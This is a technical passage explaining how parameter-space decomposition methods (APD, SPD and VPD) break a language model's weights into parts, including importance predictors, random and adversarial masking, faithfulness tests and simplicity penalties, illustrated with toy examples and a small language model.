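Unimportant subcomponents are left partly on because the predictor could otherwise perform some of the network's computation. The LessWrong post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) illustrates this with the two-dimensional identity matrix and a circle of components. The 100 full-strength components described earlier add up to 50 times the identity, but a filler equal to −49 times the identity makes the total exact. If the predictor selects the component closest to the input and everything else is off, a single component gives almost the right output, where a correct decomposition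 needs two, because the predictor has done the real computation in choosing that component.

Random masks break this arrangement because they scale the filler by unpredictable amounts. If the filler has one piece for each axis, then on an input of length 1 along an axis, the filler alone randomly shifts the output, with a standard deviation of about 14. The output is safe from such shifts only if the unimportant subcomponents do nothing on that input.

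Randomly drawn masks cover the possible combinations very unevenly. With a thousand subcomponents of zero importance, the chance that all their masks fall below one half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. SPD's training therefore almost never runs the selected subcomponents on their own, which is the one case APD's training always checks. VPD adds masks that an optimiser chooses to maximise damage.

### A larger predictor and a moving exponent

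SPD gives each subcomponent its own predictor. The predictor's only input is $v_c^{\top}a$, which measures how strongly the activations *a* entering the matrix point in the direction that the subcomponent reads. The predictor takes little compute, with 16 hidden neurons in most of the toy models, but one number from one layer may not be enough. If a later layer cancels a subcomponent's effect, the network could do without that subcomponent, but the predictor can't detect this from its input. Bushnaq and colleagues raised this problem in the SPD paper.

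VPD replaces all the small predictors with one shared transformer. At every token position, this transformer takes in the 27,648 activations that enter the 24 decomposed matrices and returns 38,912 importances. It has eight layers, twice as many as the language model under study. Its attention runs in both directions, whereas the language model can use only earlier tokens. One reason to look at later tokens is that what a subcomponent does at one token may matter only for later predictions. However, this also means that the importances at a position can depend on tokens the language model has not yet reached.

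The other change concerns the exponent *p* in the importance penalty. What one would like to penalise is the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance, but a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. A low exponent comes close to a count. With *p* = 0.4, an importance of 0.01 costs 0.16 and an importance of 0.1 costs 0.40, against 1 for full importance. With *p* = 2 the same two values cost 0.0001 and 0.01, so there is almost no pressure to bring a small importance down to exactly zero. Training is much easier at the higher exponent, however. VPD starts at 2 and lowers *p* in a straight line to 0.4 over the whole run of 400,000 steps:

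$$p(t)=2-1.6\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}}.$$

The number of active subcomponents accordingly starts high and falls as training goes on.

An exponent above 1 would be risky in a sparse autoencoder, because splitting one strong latent activation among several weaker ones would lower the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the SPD paper that importances do not create the same incentive. If training splits a necessary subcomponent in half, both halves are still necessary, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty doubles.

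### The price of a short list

The penalty and the output losses pull against each other, and the small example shows by how much. Keep the three original pieces fixed, leave the importance of $P_1$ at 1, and give $P_2$ and $P_3$ a common importance *g*. On the input (1, 0), the squared output error averages $(1-g)^2/6$ over the random draws. With *p* = 1 and a penalty coefficient β, training minimises

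$$\frac{(1-g)^2}{6}+\beta\,(1+2g),$$

which is smallest at $g=1-6\beta$ as long as β is below one sixth. For β = 0.01 the importance is 0.94 and the error 0.0006. For β = 0.1 the importance falls to 0.4 and the error rises a hundredfold, to 0.06. Beyond one sixth, the two pieces drop off the list altogether. The pieces add up to the original matrix in every case, so the weight-sum condition does not register the difference.

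Better pieces would remove the conflict in this example. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the same holds for SPD as a whole in an ideal setting, where any penalty above zero, however small, would lead to the decomposition they want. This setting requires unlimited numerical precision, a loss with no noise from the choice of batch, and inactive mechanisms that have no influence on the output. The last condition fails in superposition, where inactive mechanisms always affect the output slightly. Removing them therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, and the penalty coefficient determines how large a mechanism's influence must be for it to count as used.

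Bushnaq and colleagues varied the coefficient on the importance penalty in a toy model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. When the penalty was too weak, a single input feature made many subcomponents important. When it was too strong, the importances sank far below 1, the output errors grew, and SPD split a matrix into about 100 pieces instead of the correct 50. SPD allowed masks to go slightly below zero, and the developers report in the VPD paper that most of the spurious splitting disappears once masks cannot be negative. The importance penalty is still one of the settings that need the most tuning in VPD.

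No formula gives the right value, but the SPD paper offers rules of thumb: the loss in performance should be almost negligible, the output errors should be no larger than leakage from superposition could explain, and most inputs should have some importances of 1. It also suggests inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and checking that the decomposition finds it. These checks narrow the range, but deciding what counts as "almost negligible" still requires judging how much error to accept for a simpler account.

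In the 67-million-parameter language model, the cross-entropy loss rises from 2.72 with all the subcomponents on to 2.94 with only those whose importance is above zero. Both figures come from the same subcomponents, with the same sum. The extra 0.22 nats are a residue in the output that appears only when the network runs on the short list of subcomponents that is supposed to explain that output.

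Bushnaq and colleagues would like to avoid fixing the compromise between brevity and accuracy in advance. They suggest training the predictor to give each subcomponent a cut-off instead of a single importance. A reader could then move from a short, rough list of the subcomponents an input uses to a longer and more accurate one, and in the limit to a list that reproduces the original model's performance. This would make the trade-off visible but would not remove it.

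### An uninterpreted network in the explanation

The dimensions in the VPD paper imply that the predictor has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the entire language model. Nobody has interpreted these weights, so it is unclear how much a decomposition explains when it relies on the predictor to determine which parts matter.

The developers hold that the predictor's complexity does no harm. Bushnaq and colleagues contrast the predictor with the part of a sparse autoencoder that computes the latents. If only a very complicated function can find a latent in the activations, one may doubt that the network represents it. In SPD, however, any method of predicting importances is acceptable in principle. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* explains that the predictor only sets the lower limit of each mask, and cannot help to compute the output because the mask itself is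 random. Researchers can also check the predictor's lists by removing the subcomponents it marks as unimportant, in various combinations, and seeing whether the output changes.

This is a good defence of the lists, provided that the masks prevent the predictor from computing anything. VPD's training losses never use the importances themselves as masks. If they did, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, almost perfect reconstruction in that mode would be trivial to achieve and would not be evidence that the decomposition had captured the network's computation. The defence therefore depends on how well the tests with random and worst-case masks constrain the predictor.

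Even a correct list of subcomponents does not give the rule that determines which ones matter on an input. In SPD's toy models, researchers can read that rule from a graph, because each predictor turns one number into another. The LessWrong post plots these curves for a toy model with five features. They rise from 0 to 1 at a threshold, which tends to be slightly higher in the second matrix, where the features interfere with each other. A shared transformer has no such graph, so researchers have to work out when a subcomponent matters by looking at texts on which its importance is high, much as they do for the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

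The original network has no selector either, and it uses all its weights on every input. Goodfire likens SPD to distilling the model into a very fine-grained mixture of experts, an architecture in which a router sends each input to a few of many small subnetworks. The router there is part of the model, so a full account of the model would have to cover it. SPD and VPD add the selector to stand in for something the network does by other means. Braun and colleagues make this point about APD when they compare it with transcoders. A transcoder's own thresholds filter out interference between overlapping features, whereas in APD the selection of components does the filtering.

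VPD also measures a subcomponent's activity without a predictor, by multiplying $v_c^{\top}a$ by the length of $u_c$. This gives the size of what the subcomponent adds to its matrix's output. A subcomponent can be highly active by this measure and still have an importance of zero, because later layers suppress its effect in ways that neither measure captures.

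## Whether unselected components still affect the output

APD tests its selection of components by switching off all the unselected ones at once and comparing the output with the original network's. But the unselected components can pass this test even if removing any one of them alone would change the output, as the cancelling pieces $P_2$ and $P_3$ did in the earlier example.

Suppose that component A adds 3 to one of the network's outputs and component B subtracts 3. Removing only A lowers the output by 3, and removing only B raises it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so testing them only together would suggest that neither matters.

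Random masks expose the pair. If A and B both have an importance of zero, their masks $r_A$ and $r_B$ are independent draws between 0 and 1, and the output is off by

$$3r_A-3r_B .$$

A uniform draw has a variance of 1/12, so the squared error averages 9 × (1/12 + 1/12) = 1.5. The typical error is about 1.2, and the largest possible error is 3. The draws have to be independent, because using one draw *r* for both components would always give 3*r* − 3*r* = 0. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues count both members of such a pair as causally important, even though removing them together has no effect.

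The same weakness appears in the 67-million-parameter language model. Given the text "The princess lost her crown", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for a small set that preserves this prediction. With everything else off, six were enough, and they raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. With random masks on the rest, it reached 0.969. But when an optimiser chose those masks, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search with random masks kept 14 subcomponents, which failed just as badly under optimised masks. A search that included optimised masks kept 150, and the optimiser could then lower the probability only to 0.443.

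Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb by predicting a pronoun. None of the six suppresses competing predictions, but suppression is unnecessary as long as the pathways that produce those predictions are also off. A competing pathway and its suppressor form a cancelling pair on a larger scale.

In a second case, the text "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one attention layer's output subcomponents at "v" from the original model cuts this to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. Yet in a pruned set of 158 subcomponents, deleting that layer's output subcomponents leaves the probability close to 1 if everything outside the set stays off. With optimised masks, it drops to 0.021. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of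 the earlier research on circuits, which often looks for the smallest part of a network that still gives the right answer.

### Removal in any combination

SPD and VPD both set a stricter requirement. The output must stay the same whichever unimportant components one removes, and whether one removes them fully or partly. If $W'(r)$ stands for the masked weights, the condition is

$$f(x\,|\,W'(r))\approx f(x\,|\,W)\qquad\text{for every choice of } r \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

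The VPD paper requires every set of components that contains the important ones to be enough to produce the output, and calls this mechanistic faithfulness. With ten unimportant components there are 1,024 such sets, and switching all ten off tests only one of them. In a language model, the masks can also differ between token positions.

Partially removing a component is a separate test from removing it fully because networks are nonlinear. For example, a component might supply a value *z* = 2 to two neurons that together compute max(0, *z*) − 2 max(0, *z* − 1), which gives 0. Removing the component makes *z* = 0, and the result is still 0. Removing half of it makes *z* = 1, and the result is 1. The component does affect the neurons, but the result happens to be the same when the component is fully present and when it is fully removed.

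An explanation can meet even the strict requirement and still omit a part that the network runs. Bushnaq and colleagues mention self-repair in the SPD paper, where a network makes up for a missing part. Suppose that components A and B each contribute 1 to an output that the network caps at 1, so the output falls only if both are missing. Giving A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0 meets the requirement, because B's mask makes no difference while A is on. The reverse assignment also meets it. Since the importance penalty favours listing only one of them, the explanation omits a backup that the network computes every time. This residue is in the description, since nothing is missing from the weights or the output.

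### Lookup tables, splitting and combined explanations

The requirement does exclude the lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each training input. In the small version given earlier, only the stored answer for (1, 0) has an importance of 1 on that input. With masks $r_2$ and $r_3$ on the stored answers for (1, 1) and (1, −1), and $r_4$ on the leftover piece, the output is

$$(2+2r_2+2r_3-4r_4,\;\; 3r_2-3r_3).$$

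The masked output equals the correct output, (2, 0), when the three masks are all 0 or all 1. Under random masks, the squared error averages 3.5, nearly the correct output's squared length of 4. The worst masks give (6, 0) or (−2, 0).

A stored answer is harmless on another input only if its component does not respond to that input. Rank-one components in a single matrix can each respond to their own input and not to the others' only if those inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix that takes in 768 numbers can have at most 768 linearly independent inputs, whereas VPD's training run on the language model processed about 13 billion token positions. Allowing slight responses raises the limit, but those responses then add up as noise.

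A similar argument applies to feature splitting, where larger sparse autoencoders and transcoders produce ever finer features. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine VPD splitting a mechanism that needs only two subcomponents in this way. It would fill the mechanism's plane with many specialised subcomponents, each pointing along the activations from one training example, and mark only one at a time as important. Running only that subcomponent would give the right output. But each of the others would also respond to any input not at right angles to its direction, so masks that left them partly on would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

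Delta cannot correct the output of such a split as the filler did for the circle of 100 components, because VPD masks Delta too. In that example, the output should equal the input, but it is 50 times the input with Delta off and all the directions on, and −48 times the input with Delta and only the selected direction on. In the language model, the number of subcomponents in use stayed almost the same when the number available increased eightfold, as this argument predicts.

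Mechanistic faithfulness also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If the components in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$, then the two sets together should work on both:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big),$$

and likewise for $x_2$. From the point of view of $x_1$, the components added from $S_2$ are either important already or unimportant ones that happen to be on.

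The lookup table fails here too. When the stored answers for (1, 0) and (1, 1) are used together, they return (4, 3) on both inputs, but the correct outputs are (2, 0) and (2, 3). If one component instead doubles the first entry and another triples the second, only the first is needed for (1, 0) and both are needed for (1, 1), but using both gives the correct output for either input.

For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned the text "The prince lost his crown" and kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the set of 150 for "princess". If both sets are correct, the 215 subcomponents they contain together should still favour "her" after "princess" and "his" after "prince". In principle, one could extend this approach from single texts to narrow tasks, and then to the whole model.

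### Searching for the worst masks

Nobody can test every combination of masks, and random draws can badly underestimate the worst one. Suppose 100 cancelling pairs like A and B affect the same output. Random masks produce a typical error of about 12, because most errors offset one another. The worst masks remove every A and keep every B, which produces an error of 300. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, an optimiser could find masks under which the decomposition performed worse than random guessing.

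VPD therefore adds an adversarial loss. Its masks have the same form as before, $m=g+(1-g)\,r$, but an optimiser now sets the numbers *r*, which the paper calls sources, to make the output as wrong as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial-recon}}=\max_{r}\;\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b|W),\,f(x_b|W'(r))\big).$$

Here *B* is the number of texts in the batch and *D* is the KL divergence. The optimiser can alter only components that the decomposition marks as at least partly removable. These include Delta, so the optimiser can switch Delta off if it contains something the network needs.

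The search uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each source in the direction that increases the error. For the single pair A and B, the squared error is $9(r_A-r_B)^2$, and its slopes are $18(r_A-r_B)$ for A and the negative of that for B. Starting from sources of 0.6 and 0.5, with a step size of 0.1, the search proceeds as follows:

| Step | Source of A | Source of B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
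| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |

The second step would have taken A's source to 1.61 and B's to −0.51, but VPD clamps both to the range from 0 to 1 because a mask above 1 would amplify a component and a negative mask would reverse it, rather than remove it. If the sources had started equal, both slopes would have been zero and the search would have found nothing. A low adversarial error therefore shows only that this search did not find damaging masks.

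A thorough search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD keeps its sources from one batch to the next and improves them a little each time. In the language model, each of the 64 places in a batch has its own source for every subcomponent at each of 512 token positions, or about 1.3 billion sources in all. The optimiser updates them three times per training step, by roughly 0.01 each time, so a source needs about 33 training steps to move from 0 to 1, but the text in its place changes at every step. As with the random masks, each run masks only a random subset of the matrices.

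The random and adversarial losses have equal weight in training. The random loss keeps training from stalling early on, and later keeps it from improving the worst case at the expense of the average one. Bushnaq and colleagues compared this setup with an otherwise identical run that had no adversarial loss. They found that the adversarial loss helped most when the sources were small, so that the unimportant subcomponents were nearly all off, a case that random draws almost never produce.

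Keeping the sources is risky because training might push them into a position from which small steps no longer find anything harmful, making the adversarial loss useless. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start with fresh sources on every batch and take more steps. They also give each subcomponent the same source on every text in the batch, to keep the search from exploiting noise.

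### Noise from idle circuits

Requiring robustness to every possible mask would rule out some decompositions that researchers want to accept, because in superposition even circuits that an input does not use add a little noise. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, most of this noise starts in the active circuits, whose signals leak into idle ones and return in the next layer. The total stays small because the contributions point in nearly unrelated directions. A reader worked out in the discussion under *Circuits in Superposition* that the sum of such contributions grows only with the square root of their number.

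Suppose that 1,000 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.01 × √1000, or 0.32. How much the output changes depends on which circuits one removes:

| Idle circuits removed | Typical change in the output |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.32 |
| A random fraction of each | 0.18 |
| Only those whose noise is negative | 5 |

In the last case, about 500 circuits each contribute 0.01, and nothing offsets these contributions. An optimiser that can choose the masks will find this combination, even though the circuits are separate and none does anything useful on this input.

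The gap between ordinary noise and the effect of deliberately chosen masks widens as networks grow. With 100,000 idle circuits that each contribute either +0.001 or -0.001, the ordinary noise is still 0.32, but removing only the negative contributions changes the output by 50. A larger network could tolerate its own noise equally well and still be far easier to disrupt with chosen masks.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic faults, where one choice of masks does damage on many inputs. Sharing the sources across a batch helps to separate these faults from noise. Suppose the noise has unrelated signs on each of 128 texts. Masks that match the signs on one text change its output by 5, but on any other text they remove about 500 circuits with mixed signs, which changes the output by only about 0.22. A cancelling pair present in every text could still produce an error of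 3 on all 128. In training, each place in the batch has its own sources, but the texts keep changing, which has a similar but weaker effect.

VPD's requirement is also stricter than necessary because VPD masks subcomponents separately. If A and B are two rank-one parts of one larger component, researchers would only remove them together, so the cancellation would do no harm. But VPD groups subcomponents into components only after training, so it penalises such pairs during training. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this makes much difference.

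Idle circuits leave a residue even in a good decomposition. They are part of the weight sum but have zero importance, so a short explanation omits them and the noise they add. In the example, omitting them changes the output by about 0.32. The reduced network may even compute the intended function more cleanly, but its output differs slightly from the original's. An exact weight sum cannot prevent this, because keeping the noise would mean including all 1,000 idle circuits in the explanation for every input.

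In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues accept that idle circuits "really are *somewhat* involved" in computing the output, and that a description without them is mostly, but not completely, mechanistically faithful. They consider the omission worthwhile because it causes serious errors only for extremely rare combinations of masks. The example supports this view, since with equal numbers of positive and negative circuits, random masks produce errors with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and an error of 1 would be eleven standard deviations from the average.

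Real networks may not divide neatly into active circuits and noise. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that mechanistic analysis of whole models may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference between weights. Another article in the thread traces how a model completes the word "acetylcholine". The researchers could not tell which weights improve predictions in some other context and which are noise that the model tolerates. If the two are hard to distinguish, dropping the weaker contributions may also remove small but real mechanisms.

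### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, but they propose a practical one. A decomposition is robust enough if the removals researchers are likely to perform will not break it on the inputs they care about. A failure may not matter much if it affects only a few inputs.

This works well for editing a model. To erase some of a model's biology knowledge, for example, a researcher might switch off subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology, then use the edited model on other texts. The researcher chooses the subcomponents by subject and switches off the same ones for every text, so the choice is unlikely to match the pattern of noise on any one text. In the example with 1,000 idle circuits, removing any number of them without regard to sign typically changes the output by no more than about 0.3.

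Combining explanations of individual texts to explain a narrow task requires a more robust decomposition, because one would leave on every component that is important for any text in that task. These components are related, so their noise might add up instead of averaging out. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest focusing the adversarial search on components that are important for other texts in the same batch. This would test the relevant combinations without requiring robustness to every possible mask. They are unsure whether their present decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations this way.

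The practical answer is least reassuring when an optimiser decides what to remove. The search that reduced the prediction of "her" to six subcomponents adjusted its removals to a single text, which the biology example assumes will not happen. Those six subcomponents produced the desired word but left out most of the computation behind it. Finding short explanations by optimisation therefore requires either a much more robust decomposition or adversarial masks in the search, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to obtain the set of 150.

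The decomposition of the language model could be improved by either standard. It holds up moderately well against about 20 steps of adversarial search but fails completely against 160. Independent noise is unlikely to explain all of that failure, because the search had to use the same masks on 128 texts. One could check this by applying the masks found on one batch to a new batch, where damage from noise would mostly disappear but damage from a systematic fault would persist. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want complete robustness, but they suspect that a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs.

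## What the simplicity terms leave undescribed

Treating the whole network as one component would satisfy the weight-sum constraint exactly, give the shortest possible list of components for every input, and leave an adversarial search nothing to remove. To rule this out, a method has to penalize one large component more than several small ones. APD, SPD and VPD each do this differently.

### Charging for rank

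APD's penalty comes from counting the bits needed to write an explanation down. To the log₂ *C* bits for naming one of *C* components, Braun and colleagues add α bits for stating how strongly each of its rank-one pieces acts. Two rank-one pieces that always act together cost 2 log₂ *C* + 2α bits as separate components, but only log₂ *C* + 2α as a single component of rank two. For an input *x*, the total is

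$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c}a_c(x)\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big),$$

where $a_c(x)$ is 1 if component *c* influences the output and 0 if it does not, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of the component in layer *l*. The value of α sets the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0 rank is free, and the cheapest solution is the whole network as one component. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one. Researchers have to choose a value in between.

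Rank changes in whole steps, which gives training no slope to follow, so APD penalises singular values instead. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose directions are at right angles to each other. The singular values are the strengths of those pieces, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_{c}s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^{p},\qquad 0<p<1,$$

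where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component *c* in layer *l*, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the selected components and 0 for the rest. The inner sum is the Schatten norm of the matrix, raised to the power *p*. With *p* = ½, singular values of 3 and 4 cost 1.73 + 2 = 3.73. A single singular value of 5 has the same sum of squares but costs only 2.24, so training tends to concentrate a component in few directions.

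Making a component smaller also lowers the same penalty. Suppose the correct component has one singular value of 1, and training chooses its size *s* to minimise $(1-s)^2+0.1\sqrt{s}$, where the first term is the error in the weight sum. The best *s* is about 0.975. The other 2.5 per cent is then missing from the sum unless another component supplies it. Since the penalty counts only selected components, a component that the input does not use can hold the missing part without adding to the penalty. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a tension between APD's simplicity and weight-sum terms. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty partly explains why APD's components came out too small in a toy model.

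Rank also depends on how the architecture divides a computation into layers. A rank-one operation has a total rank of one in a single matrix but two when spread over two layers, even if the algorithm is identical. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores such differences. They speculate that the local learning coefficient could be adapted for this purpose. This quantity from statistical learning theory measures how freely weights can vary without harming performance.

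### Several jobs in one rank-one matrix

SPD has no simplicity penalty. Its subcomponents have rank one by construction, so a full-rank matrix can no longer count as a single, lightly penalized unit. An input that uses the whole matrix incurs the importance penalty for many subcomponents. SPD also removes the pressure to shrink the weights, since the importance penalty acts on the masks rather than on the size of the weights.

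A rank-one matrix can still contain more than one mechanism. In a footnote to the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give an example based on a construction called ping-pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and groups of eight share exactly the same origin or target neurons. If eight circuits read different directions $v_1,\dots,v_8$ but write to the same direction *u*, their sum is

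$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}u\,v_i^{\top}=u\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8}v_i\Big)^{\top},$$

which again has rank one. The merged matrix is important whenever any of its eight circuits is. If all 64 circuits are active equally often, the merged matrix is important on one eighth of inputs. Eight separate subcomponents would each be important on one sixty-fourth, which also adds up to one eighth. The importance penalty is therefore the same either way, and training has no reason to separate them. The merged version reproduces the weights and the output, but a reader would find one component where the network has eight circuits.

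Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in several unrelated computations, usually two. Which computation a subcomponent took part in depended on whether the incoming activations pointed strongly along *v* or strongly against it. A rank-one matrix outputs a positive multiple of *u* in the first case and a negative multiple in the second, and later neurons can respond quite differently to the two.

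VPD adds a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. For a batch of *B* texts with *T* token positions each,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency-minimality}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}n_c^l\,\log_2(1+n_c^l),\qquad n_c^l=\sum_{b,t}|g_{b,t,c}^l|^{p}.$$

If all importances are 0 or 1, $n_c^l$ is the number of positions in the batch where the subcomponent is important. VPD's batches on the language model had 32,768 positions. The merged matrix in the example would be important at 4,096 of them, giving a penalty of 1.50. Eight separate subcomponents, each important at 512 positions, would have a total penalty of 1.13, so separating them now lowers the penalty.

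Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, but they also offer an argument for the logarithm. A computer stores weights with finite precision, and the rounding error in a subcomponent does a little damage each time the subcomponent is used. To keep the total damage fixed, a subcomponent used on more inputs needs more bits, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. The argument assumes that a rounding error of a given size does equal damage in every subcomponent.

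The penalty cannot separate every pair of jobs. Splitting a subcomponent helps only if each half returns zero on the inputs where the other half is used. If one job occurs on activations *a* and the other on −*a*, no such split exists, because a matrix that returns zero for *a* also returns zero for −*a*.

It can also split a rule that researchers would want to keep whole. Suppose a subcomponent writes *u* whenever the current word is "he" or "she", and the activations for the two words are at right angles. Replacing it with two subcomponents, one for each word, would give the same output under every mask, with the same importance penalty and a lower frequency penalty. VPD's objective does not distinguish this case from the eight circuits, although here the original subcomponent is arguably the better description.

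Mixed subcomponents remain in the decomposed language model even with the penalty. On the text "The princess lost her crown", one of the subcomponents that pass on the information that "princess" is female also appears to be active in unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their choice of penalty is optimal, and they say that no general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity exists.

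The rank-one constraint and the frequency penalty don't apply to Delta, the leftover that makes the total exact, so Delta can have any rank. Only the penalty on its squared size limits it, and that penalty depends on the sum of the squared singular values, not on how many there are. For example, two 768-by-768 matrices can have the same squared size even if one has rank one and the other has 768 equal singular values. VPD's size penalty is the same for both, but the Schatten penalty with *p* = ½ is 146 times as high for the second. If the ablation tests missed a complicated computation in Delta, no other term would break it into simpler parts.

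### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism that uses several directions or several layers needs more than one subcomponent, and each may mean little on its own. In one of SPD's toy models, 50 subcomponents of an output matrix were all important together. Only their sum mattered, and the individual subcomponents did not line up with any particular directions. The researchers could group them by eye because they knew how the toy model worked.

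For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents with a clustering algorithm that again minimises description length. With *k* groups, the cost is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ counts the token positions at which at least one member of group *i* is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The first term is the cost of naming the group to someone who already has the full list. The second is the cost of writing out its contents for someone who wants to understand a single input and has no list. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, choosing at random but strongly favouring the cheapest merges. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the cost.

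As in APD, the result depends on α. Take two subcomponents that are important equally often, and let *q* be the fraction of the first one's positions at which the second is also important. Merging them lowers the cost if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

The language model's decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, so log₂ *k* starts at about 13.3. With α = 1, the algorithm would merge the pair if they overlapped at more than 13 per cent of positions. The threshold rises to 60 per cent with α = 10 and 94 per cent with α = 100. Two researchers with the same subcomponents could therefore report very different components if they chose different values of α. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and accept that their groups may not be the best ones.

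The algorithm also counts only overlaps at the same token position, although attention moves information between positions. In the "princess" example, one subcomponent reads the word's gender at "princess" and another writes it at "lost". If two such subcomponents are never important at the same position, *q* is zero and no positive α will merge them, however closely they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Its query and key parts might never be important at the same position.

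Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups because most subcomponents made sense without them. This is convenient for reading individual subcomponents, but their definition of simplicity concerns whole components, and the published analyses contain little information about how simple those are.

### Interactions between subcomponents

Even an ideal grouping would describe only the weights the network uses on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that keeping this description short is "merely a proxy measure" for what they want, a short description of the computation itself.

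Suppose one subcomponent contributes *x* to a neuron and another contributes *y*, and the neuron computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1). If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the neuron acts as a logical AND, because it outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A linear unit that computes *x* + *y* − 1 depends on the same two subcomponents and gives the same output when *x* and *y* are both 1. When they are both 0, the neuron outputs 0 but the linear unit outputs −1. A list of the subcomponents that matter when *x* and *y* are both 1 would be correct for either unit, so it can't be used to tell which one the network contains.

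Connections into an MLP's first matrix, and into the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer, are easy to describe because their inputs are sums of earlier contributions, apart from a normalisation step that rescales them. Connections into the second MLP matrix are harder to describe because its inputs come from 3,072 neurons, each of which may depend nonlinearly on every subcomponent of the first matrix.

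Attention is an intermediate case. An attention score, which measures how relevant one position is to another, is exactly a sum of contributions from pairs of one query and one key subcomponent. The language model's second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs for each attention head. But the softmax then turns the scores into shares, and each share depends on all the scores at once.

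Bushnaq and colleagues trace the connections with attribution graphs. Each node is a subcomponent at a token position, and each edge has a weight that estimates how much one subcomponent contributes directly to another:

$$\operatorname{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

Here *a* is a subcomponent's activation and *g* its importance. The asterisk means the calculation blocks every route through other subcomponents. Suppose a source raises its target directly at a rate of 1, and raises an intermediate subcomponent at a rate of 2, which in turn raises the target at a rate of 3. The ordinary derivative is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, but the derivative with the indirect route blocked is 1. Blocking indirect routes lets a reader follow the information one step at a time, which is how the researchers found the two pathways that lead to "her".

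The edges show where information flows on a particular prompt, but not the rule that combines it. When *x* and *y* are both 1 in the example above, the neuron and the linear unit both have a slope of 1 with respect to each input, so their attributions are identical. The graphs also bring back APD's problem with saturated softmaxes, which SPD and VPD avoid when they select components. Positive and negative contributions can cancel when averaged over many prompts, so Bushnaq and colleagues also compute a version based on absolute values.

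Nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues contrast it with a *computational graph*, which would include the function at every node and could run without the original model. They describe their own explanations as incomplete by that standard. In the "princess" case, the known weights and importances of 150 subcomponents still do not describe how the model arrives at "her".

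The difficulty of filling this gap depends on how many subcomponents interact at each nonlinearity, and there is some reason to expect few. For example, a network that looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and adds months of the year in the same MLP does better if the two circuits do not disturb each other. Bushnaq and colleagues also speculate that their training favours weak interactions, because it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if they all affect one another.

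They made a preliminary check on the first matrix of each MLP. For every pair of subcomponents they computed

$$I_{c,c'}=\frac{\sum_i|u_{i,c}|\,|u_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i u_{i,c}^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_{b,t}|h_{b,t,c}|\,|h_{b,t,c'}|}{\sum_{b,t}h_{b,t,c}^2},$$

where *i* runs over the neurons and *h* is a subcomponent's activation multiplied by its importance. The first factor measures whether the two write to the same neurons, and the second whether they are active at the same positions. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1.

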